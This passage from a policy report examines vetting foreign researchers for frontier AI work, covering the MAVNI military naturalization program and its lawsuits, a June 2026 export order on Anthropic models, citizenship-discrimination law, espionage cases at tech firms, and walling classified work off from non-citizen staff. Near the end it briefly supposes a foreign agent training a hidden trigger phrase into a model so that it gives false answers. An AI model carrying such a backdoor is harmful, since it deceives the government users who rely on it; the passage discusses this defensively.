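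The Army objected to this part of the report, arguing that investigations would uncover the same kinds of information about recruits in any service and that adjudicators already took it into account. That is a fair answer for recruits whose investigations were complete, but a House committee later reported that several thousand non-citizens had entered the military before theirs were finished.

### Ji Chaoqun

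The best-known counterintelligence case involves Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen who came to Chicago in 2013 to study electrical engineering. He enlisted in the Army Reserve through MAVNI in 2016. On his security questionnaire, he denied any contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years, although he was working for China's Ministry of State Security. He had bought background reports for his handler on eight people the ministry might recruit. All eight were naturalized Americans born in China or Taiwan, and most had worked for defense contractors.

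In 2018 Ji met an undercover FBI agent posing as a Chinese intelligence officer. Ji told the agent that once he had citizenship and a clearance through MAVNI, he would look for a job at the CIA, the FBI or NASA. The FBI arrested Ji that September, before he became a citizen. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Chinese agent and lying to the Army, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

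Ji's plan was what critics of fast citizenship fear, and the case shows that a false answer on the questionnaire could get past the checks at enlistment. One public prosecution among 10,400 recruits is too few to estimate how often such plans occur, and the government may know of others.

Military naturalization still carried an espionage risk after MAVNI closed. Jinchao Wei, a Chinese-born sailor, joined the Navy after the program ended. A Chinese intelligence officer recruited him while he was applying for citizenship, and he became a citizen a few months later, in May 2022. In 2025 a jury convicted him of espionage for selling information about his ship.

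### The tightening of 2016 and 2017

On September 30, 2016, the Pentagon extended MAVNI for a year but required recruits to pass every check before basic training. The checks included searches of CIA and FBI databases, a background investigation, a counterintelligence interview and a suitability decision. Doctors, nurses and speakers of some languages needed the lighter Tier 3 investigation, while speakers of other languages, such as Arabic and Hindi, needed Tier 5. The Pentagon applied these rules to new applicants and to people who had already signed contracts.

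Recruitment ended that autumn. The shutdown left an estimated 5,200 enlisted recruits waiting for checks they needed to start training, according to Documented's *Heightened Security Checks for Foreign Military Recruits Leave Many in Limbo* (2019). Many had enlisted while on student visas, and enlisting did not extend their visas. The Migration Policy Institute reports that more than 1,000 had lost legal status by May 2017. In a separate memorandum in September 2016, a senior Pentagon official had warned that the Army might release many recruits "in an undocumented status making them vulnerable to deportation".

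The government tightened the rules again in 2017. In July, USCIS began to treat the Pentagon's checks as relevant to whether a MAVNI recruit could become a citizen, so even people who had begun serving had to wait. In October, the Pentagon, which had been certifying honorable service after a day or two, began requiring active-duty troops to serve 180 days first and reservists about a year. USCIS ended naturalization at basic training in January 2018 and closed its offices at three Army bases.

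The Department of Defense's *Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest Pilot Program*, a memorandum of October 13, 2017, gave the services 180 days to finish the vetting, apart from the Tier 5 investigations, but they did not clear the backlog. The Migration Policy Institute later estimated that about 1,000 recruits were still waiting, and more than 100 remained in March 2021, according to *These Recruits Were Promised Citizenship in Exchange for Military Service* (2021). These recruits could attract the FBI's attention just by calling home.

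The delays were partly due to limited capacity across the government, whose backlog of background investigations peaked at about 725,000 in 2018. MAVNI recruits were a tiny part of that backlog, but many needed the slowest kind of investigation and had lived in countries where records were hard to check.

GAO's figures cover military naturalization as a whole, including permanent residents, who also faced longer checks from 2017. There are no equivalent public figures for MAVNI alone.

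| Fiscal year | Non-citizens who joined | Citizenship applications | Share approved | Typical processing time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,965 | 9,421 | 92% | 2.7 |
| 2016 | 8,690 | 10,094 | 91% | 3.0 |
| 2017 | 10,589 | 10,992 | 86% | 3.2 |
| 2018 | 3,057 | 2,468 | 84% | 9.7 |
| 2019 | 13,936 | 3,528 | 93% | 10.9 |
| 2020 | 11,012 | 5,903 | 93% | 7.4 |
| 2021 | 10,745 | 9,977 | 78% | 6.9 |

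The approval rate for 2021 is low mainly because 15 percent of that year's applications were still pending when USCIS supplied the data. The 2019 figures are more informative. Almost 14,000 non-citizens joined the military that year, but only about 3,500 service members applied for citizenship. Those whose cases USCIS completed had typically waited longer than civilian applicants.

The Army also began discharging MAVNI recruits, often without telling them why. In a court filing, the Army listed 502 people it had discharged between July 2017 and July 2018 (Los Angeles Times, 2018). They included recruits from Brazil, Pakistan, Iran, China and Mongolia.

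### The lawsuits over delays and discharges

Recruits sued at almost every stage and usually won at least part of what they wanted. Judge Ellen Huvelle of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., heard three of the main cases.

The first, *Nio v. U.S. Dep't of Homeland Sec.* (Huvelle, 2019), was brought by a class of foreign nationals in the Army's Selected Reserve who had enlisted through MAVNI. USCIS was holding their citizenship applications until the Pentagon finished its checks. In October 2017 the judge stopped the Pentagon from canceling certificates of honorable service it had already issued. In 2019 she ruled that USCIS could not make the reservists wait for the Pentagon's decision on their suitability for the military.

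*Kirwa* concerned reservists who could not get a certificate. In October 2017 Huvelle ordered the Pentagon to stop blocking the applications of three soldiers who had enlisted for eight years. She wrote that every day of delay left them "in limbo and in fear of removal", Courthouse News reported. She later extended the protection to other reservists who had enlisted before the October rule and had served at least one drill period.

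Lucas Calixto, a Brazilian-born reservist, sued over the discharges in June 2018. The Army took him back and suspended further discharges within weeks. The case became a class action and settled in 2022 without a final ruling on whether the discharges were lawful.

The broadest of these cases, *Samma et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), challenged the minimum periods of service for everyone, not just MAVNI recruits. The plaintiffs called the requirements arbitrary and contrary to law, and Huvelle struck them down in August 2020. She accepted that the military might need a longer record to judge whether someone was fit to serve, but held that officials "have not explained why it is necessary for eligibility to naturalize".

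The Pentagon went back to certifying service after one day of duty, and citizenship applications recovered to almost 10,000 in 2021 and about 14,000 in 2023. This suggests that the minimum service periods, rather than a lack of interest in citizenship, had held applications down.

### *Tiwari* and the equal treatment of naturalized soldiers

The case most relevant to clearances began in 2017, when Kirti Tiwari and other naturalized soldiers sued in Seattle over the September 2016 rules. Under those rules, recruits who had enlisted for their language skills could not get a clearance until they finished their first enlistment, even if they had naturalized years earlier. The Pentagon would also keep checking them throughout their service. The soldiers argued that the limit on clearances was crippling their careers.

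The Pentagon relaxed the clearance rule while the case was under way. By October 2017, MAVNI soldiers could see classified information once they became citizens, if they passed the vetting and their jobs required it. But the Pentagon still planned to monitor them throughout their military careers, with a counterintelligence assessment and new searches of intelligence databases every two years. It did not monitor other soldiers this way as a group.

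In January 2019, after a trial, Judge Thomas Zilly ruled that the special monitoring violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. He barred the Pentagon from monitoring naturalized soldiers this way merely because they had joined through MAVNI. The soldiers were challenging a policy that applied to a whole group, whereas *Egan* largely shields an officer's judgment about one person's clearance from court review.

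If Congress created fast citizenship for AI researchers, *Tiwari* suggests that the government could have trouble defending permanent extra checks on everyone who used it, so investigators would need to resolve their main doubts before the oath. However, *Tiwari* is one district court's decision and does not bind judges elsewhere. It also would not stop an adjudicator from refusing a naturalized researcher a clearance because her parents live in China. The decision matters less for people with clearances than it did in 2019, since the government now continuously vets all of them, wherever they were born.

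### The program's status in 2026

There is no public sign that the Pentagon had reopened MAVNI by December 2026. Congress has made the program's earlier mistakes harder to repeat. Since 2018, section 504 has required the military to finish all screening before recruits under its exception start training. These recruits must also have a critical skill and use it in their main daily duties. Each military department can enlist 1,000 such recruits a year before it must notify Congress.

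For several more years, the government defended its power to require longer service. In an October 2024 brief in the *Samma* appeal, the U.S. government (2024) argued that the military had decided for more than a century whether people who served only briefly deserved an "honorable" label. *Fight over Right to Restrict Naturalizations for Troops (2024)* reports that the government wanted to keep the legal right to set a minimum, while the Navy was holding citizenship ceremonies for sailors who had just finished boot camp. The government was not asking to restore the old rule at once. By January 2025 the Pentagon had rescinded the requirement and was prepared to drop its appeal. The plaintiffs did not object, according to Lyskawa's *Immigrant Military Members OK To Ax Time-In-Service Appeal* (2025).

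The military often gives recruits who leave during their first months an "uncharacterized" discharge, which is neither honorable nor dishonorable. USCIS announced in *Naturalization Guidance for Alien Service Members* (2025) that such a discharge no longer qualifies a former service member for military naturalization. The rule covers people who left on or after August 1, 2024 (Nepyork's *USCIS Alters U.S. Citizenship Path for Former Service Members*), so it does not affect the MAVNI recruits the Army discharged in 2017 and 2018.

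### What carries over to AI researchers

MAVNI's experience with investigations is the most relevant to AI researchers. The law let recruits become citizens in months, but after 2016 the wait depended on how quickly investigators could work. Suppose a new program admitted 3,000 researchers a year and investigators could finish 2,000 cases a year. After three years, 3,000 people would be waiting, even if Congress had removed every other delay. Ten labs like the hypothetical one would have 4,000 non-citizens in total, fewer people than MAVNI aimed to recruit in 2016 alone, but enough to cause a queue if they all applied together.

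Waiting for background checks would usually harm researchers less than it harmed MAVNI recruits, many of whom could neither start training nor renew their student visas. A researcher with an H-1B could keep her job and her legal status while she waited, especially if her lab had also filed for a green card. Joining a foreign army had also exposed some recruits to punishment in their home countries. A researcher would not be enlisting, but she might still attract unwelcome attention in her home country if the government advertised the program as a way to staff secret projects.

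The government changed how MAVNI recruits qualified for citizenship after they had signed contracts that bound them for years, and researchers could face the same risk. A researcher might turn down a job in London or give up a professorship in Beijing because the US government had promised her citizenship, then find two years later that the terms had changed. Congress could reduce this risk by applying the rules in force on the day she applied, setting a deadline for the investigation and protecting her legal status until it ended. These protections would be much stronger than the ones MAVNI recruits had to go to court for.

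MAVNI's exchange of service for citizenship is harder to copy. A researcher at a private lab can quit the day after becoming a citizen, whereas a soldier cannot simply resign and can lose his citizenship if he is discharged under other than honorable conditions within five years. Congress could require researchers to work for the government before they naturalize, but that work would have to be mostly unclassified because they could not yet hold clearances.

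Some researchers could also gain citizenship through military service. The hypothetical lab's 200 permanent residents could enlist now, if they met the usual age and fitness standards, and apply for citizenship under section 329. The 200 on temporary visas would need the Pentagon to revive the exception in section 504, which it could do without a new law. But the Army would have to give them AI work in uniform, and could not enlist a researcher as a reserve clerk just to make her a citizen while she kept working at her lab.

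## Excluding foreign nationals from frontier AI work

Even a fast route to citizenship would take time, and some officials have considered keeping foreign staff away from frontier models. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models for up to 18 days. A lab would find it hard to adopt such a rule by itself, because federal law protects most permanent residents from losing a job over their citizenship.

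AI companies have a problem with theft, but a citizens-only rule would not have excluded everyone convicted or charged in the best-known cases, because some of them were US citizens. The rule would also exclude many researchers whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the more powerful model on which Fable is built, only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems and infrastructure.

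On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to send either model abroad or release it to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited a law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

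The government acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Officials also worried that Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners too close to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. Neither concern was about Anthropic's foreign employees, but the order affected them because export law restricts access by nationality, regardless of the specific danger.

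Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow and says that other public models could also find the software flaws the weakness revealed. But the company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer.

Two more letters from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ended the dispute.

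| Date | Commerce Department's decision | Anthropic's foreign employees |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for both models | Barred from both without a license |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 allowed for more than 100 approved US institutions | Allowed to use Mythos 5, still barred from Fable 5 |
| June 30 | Controls on both models lifted | No license needed |

For four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could lawfully use the stronger model but not the weaker one. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the final letter also ended the license requirement for deemed exports. The letter applied only to these two models, and the department could send a similar one about a future model. MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, defended the restrictions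 to Congress on national security grounds.

### Permanent residents and the effect on research

The order almost certainly did not cover green card holders. Anthropic described it as covering every foreign national, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it included the company's "non-citizen employees". Both descriptions would include permanent residents.

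But the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, used the export rules' definition of a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this definition excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents. In the hypothetical lab, such an order would affect the 200 researchers on temporary visas rather than all 400 non-citizens.

Very little is publicly known about how the order affected Anthropic's research. Just Security reports that the company cut off its foreign employees along with its customers, but nobody has published how many people lost access or which experiments stopped. Citizens and permanent residents could keep working on both models, so teams with many visa holders were probably disrupted most. Two weeks is too short to show what a permanent ban would do, since few people change jobs or countries that fast.

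The government's legal case was weaker against customers than against researchers. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software fell outside its export rules, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under those rules. But giving an employee the weights probably counts as releasing technology.

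A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on the question. If officials tried again, a rule limited to foreign staff who handle model weights would be easier to defend legally than one covering the general public.

### Talk of a wider ban

The Anthropic letter alarmed other labs because administration officials had already discussed a broader measure, which Just Security's summary of The Information's reporting describes as barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* described fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent. The industry objected to the idea, and the June 2 executive order did not include it.

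No text of this proposal is public, so it is unclear whether it would have covered permanent residents or exempted nationals of allied countries. It is also unclear how seriously senior officials took it. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued three days after the executive order, instead offered to help labs vet their staff.

Pressure for a ban returned in the autumn. *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026) reported that advocacy groups called foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google a national security threat and complained of too little federal oversight.

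### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic's staff

The Pentagon had made a similar argument before the June order, in Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply-chain risk. In a declaration filed in the California case on March 17, 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals to build and support its models, including many from China. He said this increased the risk because China's National Intelligence Law could require them to help its government. He accepted that other American labs also employed foreign nationals, but said those companies' assurances and conduct reduced the danger.

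Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, replied in his own declaration. He said that Anthropic employees had gone through government clearance vetting, and that to his knowledge no other AI company had used cleared staff to build models for classified networks.

This answers only part of the Pentagon's point. Anyone at Anthropic with a clearance is a US citizen, so their vetting is not evidence about the Chinese citizens who worry Michael. But Michael did not say publicly how many Chinese citizens Anthropic employed, and he did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing. OpenAI and Google also recruit widely abroad, yet in May the Pentagon agreed to put their models on its classified networks, so employing foreign staff was evidently not enough on its own to disqualify a supplier.

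Neither court seems to have relied on the argument. The Congressional Research Service reports that the California judge threw out one designation in August because the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and the rules for agency decisions. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's power to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). That concern would apply even to a lab whose staff were all born in the United States.

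### What the law lets a lab do by itself

Section 1324b of Title 8 of the U.S. Code would restrict a lab that wanted to employ only citizens. It forbids employers with more than three workers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring or firing, but it protects only some people.

| Person | Protected from citizenship discrimination? |
|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Yes |
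| Permanent resident not yet eligible for citizenship | Yes |
| Permanent resident who applied within six months of becoming eligible | Usually |
| Permanent resident who became eligible and waited longer | No |
| Temporary visa holder | No |

The fifth row matters especially for Chinese researchers, because one who delays naturalizing to keep her Chinese citizenship loses this protection six months after she becomes eligible to apply.

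The law also protects citizens, so an employer can break it by favoring foreign workers. The Justice Department accused OpenAI of doing this in the case they settled in August 2026.

Employers may discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or where the attorney general decides that it is essential for doing business with the government. A lab can therefore insist on citizenship for an engineer who needs a clearance, because Executive Order 12968 requires it. The exception covers only that job. If 50 of the hypothetical lab's 1,000 jobs require clearances, the lab can't use the classified contract to justify refusing permanent residents for the other 950.

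Employers have misjudged the scope of the exception. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had limited a document review to US citizens because it misunderstood the export rules for military technology. Those rules treat permanent residents as US persons, so they did not require the restriction.

In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, which had cited export controls as a reason not to hire refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in early 2025 under the new administration. The current department might not sue a lab that excluded permanent residents, but the workers could still bring their own complaints.

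Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers national origin. It also applies to pay, promotion and assignments, so it could protect a researcher who keeps her job but loses access to the best projects. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII does not forbid a citizenship requirement as such. An employer would violate it by using citizenship as a pretext for excluding people of one national origin, and a lab that barred Chinese citizens while allowing Britons and Canadians would be open to that accusation. Title VII has its own exception for people who cannot meet a national security requirement, but the requirement must come from a statute or executive order, not from the lab.

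Visa holders may also have a claim under section 1981, a civil rights law from just after the Civil War that guarantees everyone in the country the same right to make contracts. Some federal appeals courts have applied it to private employers who refuse to hire people because they aren't citizens. The courts have not settled how far the law reaches, so a lab could not safely assume that firing everyone on an H-1B would be lawful just because section 1324b doesn't protect them.

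State law also makes it harder for labs to investigate individual employees instead of excluding foreign nationals. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a worker must disclose the investigation, get the worker's written permission and let the worker request the report. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that nobody should have to show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Congress could exempt a few sensitive AI jobs from such rules, or the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and give labs only a recommendation.

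### Licenses that depend on nationality

Export law is the most likely source of a legal requirement to exclude foreign staff. Whether a company needs a deemed-export license depends on the technology and the person's country, which under the commercial rules is the country where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A researcher born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian under those rules, though her place in the green card queue still depends on her country of birth.

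No entry on the Commerce Department's control list currently covers model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The lack of an entry is partly why the department had to write to Anthropic directly. Foreign researchers can normally work on weights without a license, though they may need one for other technology, such as some chip designs.

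A model's answers can also contain controlled technology. Just Security argues that this is most likely with powerful unreleased models and in tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, since such a test may reveal controlled information to the person running it. The lab can't always predict what the model will produce.

If the government put frontier models on the list, Chinese citizens would bear most of the burden. Existing exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers China. Each license application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee cannot do the controlled work while the application is pending.

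In the hypothetical lab, the 40 visa holders from close allies might need no export licenses, while the 80 from China would each need a separate application. The 80 Chinese permanent residents would need no licenses, even though China's intelligence law applies to them as much as to their colleagues on visas. Export licensing would therefore be a poor substitute for a citizenship rule if the aim were to protect models from people whom Beijing can command.

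### Thefts and alleged thefts

Supporters of exclusion can point to several cases from the past few years. The best proven is the case of Linwei (Leon) Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Ding took thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models. He copied material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned it into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, while arranging to run his own company in China.

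The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, but not that a Chinese agency had recruited him. His plans for a company suggest that he also hoped to make money. He took designs for computing systems rather than model weights. The case still supports part of the argument for exclusion, because Ding had ordinary access to valuable files and copied them for about a year.

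A second group of engineers has been charged but, as far as is publicly known, not convicted. In February 2026 the FBI arrested Samaneh Ghandali, who had worked at Google; her husband, Mohammad Khosravi; and her sister, Soroor Ghandali, a former Google intern. Prosecutors accuse the three of taking secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies. They allege that Samaneh Ghandali photographed her husband's work screen and opened the images in Iran.

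CNBC reported at the time that all three came from Iran, and that Samaneh Ghandali had become a US citizen, her husband was a permanent resident, and her sister was on a student visa. A citizens-only rule would have excluded the husband and sister but not Samaneh Ghandali, the one whose access Google cut off in 2023 after its security systems detected her activity.

The arrest at OpenAI described earlier has had more political effect than either of these cases, but the evidence of espionage has weakened since October. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi permanent resident, is accused of plugging a recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room on October 5. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates his arrest to October 9, four days earlier than the first reports. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, the government has not charged him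 with foreign espionage.

According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors say that the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and that the Saudi government had booked one-way flights to Riyadh for him and his family. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay whatever bail the court set. Judge Alex Tse found the offer troubling and on October 19 ordered him held.

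Tse changed his mind on November 24 and released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, CNBC reported. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. The next day they asked the court to return him to custody, and were due to argue the request on December 3.

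An older case at Twitter is a better example of spying for Saudi Arabia. The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that a jury found Abouammo guilty in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent. He had taken bribes to give Saudi officials the private data of the kingdom's critics. SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* notes that he was a US citizen. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi colleague accused in the same case, had flown home years before the charges.

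The table compares two possible bans. One exempts only citizens, and the other also exempts permanent residents, following the definition in the June order.

| Person | Legal position | Barred by a citizens-only rule? | Barred by the June definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Convicted | Yes | Only if he had no green card |
| Samaneh Ghandali | Charged | No | No |
| Mohammad Khosravi | Charged | Yes | No |
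| Soroor Ghandali | Charged | Yes | Yes |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Charged, not with espionage | Yes | No |
| Ahmad Abouammo | Convicted | No | No |

The table lists six well-known defendants, not a sample, so it can't show how often non-citizens steal secrets. It does show that the choice of definition matters, because the June order would have left Alfozan and Khosravi with full access.

The case for exclusion does not depend on these people being typical. Model weights are files, and once a foreign government has a copy, no court can get it back. Labs also know much less than the government about which employees a foreign intelligence service has approached. If China could obtain a model that cost billions of dollars to build through a single theft, a lab might reasonably accept a large loss of talent to make that theft a little less likely. The argument is much weaker if the lab can get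 most of the same protection by restricting access to the weights.

Labs are also spending more on catching spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) includes hiring data compiled by Reuters. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 through mid-November, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. It is unclear from the data whether these teams have stopped any thefts, but they can also investigate Americans, whom a citizenship rule would not exclude.

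### What exclusion would cost a lab

A citizens-only rule would remove 400 of the hypothetical lab's 1,000 researchers from frontier work, and it would disrupt the work of many who remained. Suppose that the lab is organized in teams of five and that non-citizens are spread randomly among them. The share of teams that would lose at least one member is then:

1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 percent

The June definition would remove only the 200 visa holders. If staff were assigned to teams at random, 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, of five-person teams would lose at least one member. Real teams are less evenly mixed, so fewer would be affected, but each affected team would lose more people. The lab could regroup its citizens and hire more of them, but that would take time, and competitors abroad could hire the people it had let go.

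Just Security makes this last point about China, which recruits foreign-trained scientists through government programs such as Qiming. When the June order appeared, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. There is no public sign that many did, but the government withdrew the order too quickly to test his prediction properly. Most of the China-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had stayed through years of political suspicion, but they might react differently to being barred from the work.

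A ban on all foreign persons would also treat citizens of allied countries like citizens of rival ones. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote on X that it made no sense to favor selling advanced AI chips to China while banning Britons from using American models. Limiting the ban to Chinese citizens would meet that objection. But the narrower ban would still cover 160 people in the hypothetical lab, the largest group of non-citizens there, and a lab that adopted it without a government order would risk a national origin lawsuit under Title VII.

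### Yao Shunyu and the staff of DeepSeek

Two researchers named Yao Shunyu left American labs in 2025. Both studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing before earning doctorates in the United States. One was known for his research on AI agents at OpenAI. He joined the Chinese company Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist that December.

The other Yao, a physicist by training, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind after less than a year. He wrote on his website that his strong disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China made up about 40 percent of his reason for leaving. Anthropic had called China an adversarial nation when it tightened its rules on selling to Chinese-owned firms.

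Neither man left because of a rule against foreign staff, but the physicist's case suggests that some researchers will leave a lab over its language about their home country, before it restricts their work. Anthropic lost him, but the United States did not, since he moved to another American company. An industry-wide ban would have prevented that move. The OpenAI researcher's move to Tencent is a clearer loss to a Chinese competitor, though he may have gone because Tencent could offer him a bigger role.

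DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model surprised American companies in January 2025, raises the question of whether China needs researchers from American labs. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied more than 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025). More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most for just a year.

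These results weaken the case for exclusion. China can evidently build strong models with people who never had access to American labs, so keeping Chinese citizens out would deny it less than supporters hope. The results also weaken the claim that driving Chinese researchers away would help Beijing decisively, since it already has many good ones. Papers list authors but not what each contributed, so the study can't show whether the quarter with American experience contributed more than their share.

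Zegart and Johnston themselves concluded that the United States can no longer assume that the world's best researchers will come and stay.

### Qian Xuesen

Opponents of exclusion often cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who came from China in 1935 to study and later helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The rules were looser then, and Qian did secret military research during the Second World War while still a Chinese citizen. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany, where he questioned Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

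In June 1950, the government revoked Qian's clearance because the FBI believed he had been a member of the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it. Unable to continue his work, he prepared to return to China, but officials seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and then kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in September 1955, while the two governments were negotiating over American prisoners in China. The following year he began leading the Chinese missile program, and he remained central to it for decades. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, later called forcing him out the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

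We can't know how China's missile program would have developed without Qian, since China also had Soviet help in the late 1950s and other scientists trained abroad. Qian might have left even if he had kept his clearance, though his citizenship application suggests that he meant to stay. His is also a single case, so it can't show what most excluded researchers would do.

Qian's case most closely parallels AI in the government's difficulty in dealing with someone who already knew its secrets. Officials thought he was too risky to trust with classified work and too dangerous to let leave the country, and holding him for five years only postponed the problem. A non-citizen who has helped train a frontier model still remembers the methods after she loses access to the weights. The government has no general power to keep her in the country, so if a ban pushed her out, she could take that knowledge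 to a rival sooner than if she had kept her job.

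## Separating classified work from non-citizen staff

A lab that wants classified contracts can keep its non-citizen researchers if no classified information reaches them. Separating the work is fairly easy when the lab delivers a finished model and harder when it tests or adapts a model with classified material. If the training itself is classified, the lab can separate little of the work, because the people who build a model have to know how it was trained.

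| Arrangement | What goes into the classified area | What can come out | Work left for non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model on a classified network | Weights, software, manuals | Descriptions of faults, with secrets removed | Nearly everything before delivery |
| Testing or adapting a model in a closed facility | A finished model and the government's secret questions or data | Scores and general findings that officials approve | Training the model and fixing general problems |
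| Secret training of a frontier model | Published research, chips, ordinary software | Very little | Tools and research that do not reveal the methods |

### Delivering a finished model

In most of the labs' known classified work, the whole research staff trains a model in ordinary offices, and the company then copies the weights to a classified network with no internet connection. Cleared citizens install and run the model there. Users' questions, uploaded documents and the model's answers all stay on that network.

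A Chinese citizen who helped train the model knows a lot about it, but none of that knowledge is classified, and she doesn't learn what the Pentagon asks the model. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. If so, the deployment doesn't reveal classified information to staff in the company's offices, whatever their citizenship.

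This separation protects the government's secrets from the lab's staff, but a researcher working for a foreign government could still train a hidden weakness into a model before it reaches the network, such as a phrase that makes it give false answers. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement protects better against tampering after delivery than against a flaw already in the weights, which the cleared team would have to find by testing.

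The boundary also makes faults harder to fix. Suppose the convoy-planning model from the earlier example again routes trucks over bridges that don't exist, and the researcher who best understands this failure is a British citizen with no access to the contract. He can't see the question, the map or the answer. A cleared colleague can try to reproduce the fault with an invented map, have a reviewer confirm that the example reveals nothing secret, and send it to him. He can then repair the model, and the company can deliver a new version. But if the fault appears only with the real map, he can't study it.

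Every such fault has to pass through the cleared team, which may be small. If faults arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and go through the team one at a time, a standard formula gives the average time from report to solution:

average weeks per fault = 1 ÷ (faults the team can handle per week − faults that arrive per week)

If a team of ten engineers can handle ten faults a week and receives eight, each fault takes half a week on average to resolve. If one engineer resigns and the team can handle only nine, the average doubles to a week. If it could handle only eight and a half, the average would be two weeks. The lab can't quickly replace the engineer with a colleague who has no clearance, and under the contractors' manual, it may not keep a reserve of cleared staff.

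### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft tried to avoid this bottleneck by letting uncleared experts make repairs while cleared Americans supervised. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that engineers in China had helped maintain Defense Department cloud systems this way for nearly a decade.

The systems held Impact Level 4 and 5 data, which is sensitive but unclassified. Department rules limited access to US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents, but Microsoft's engineers were spread around the world. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with federal officials for the company, said that maintaining the cloud entirely with US citizens would have made it too expensive for the government. Microsoft instead used contractors to hire "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances.

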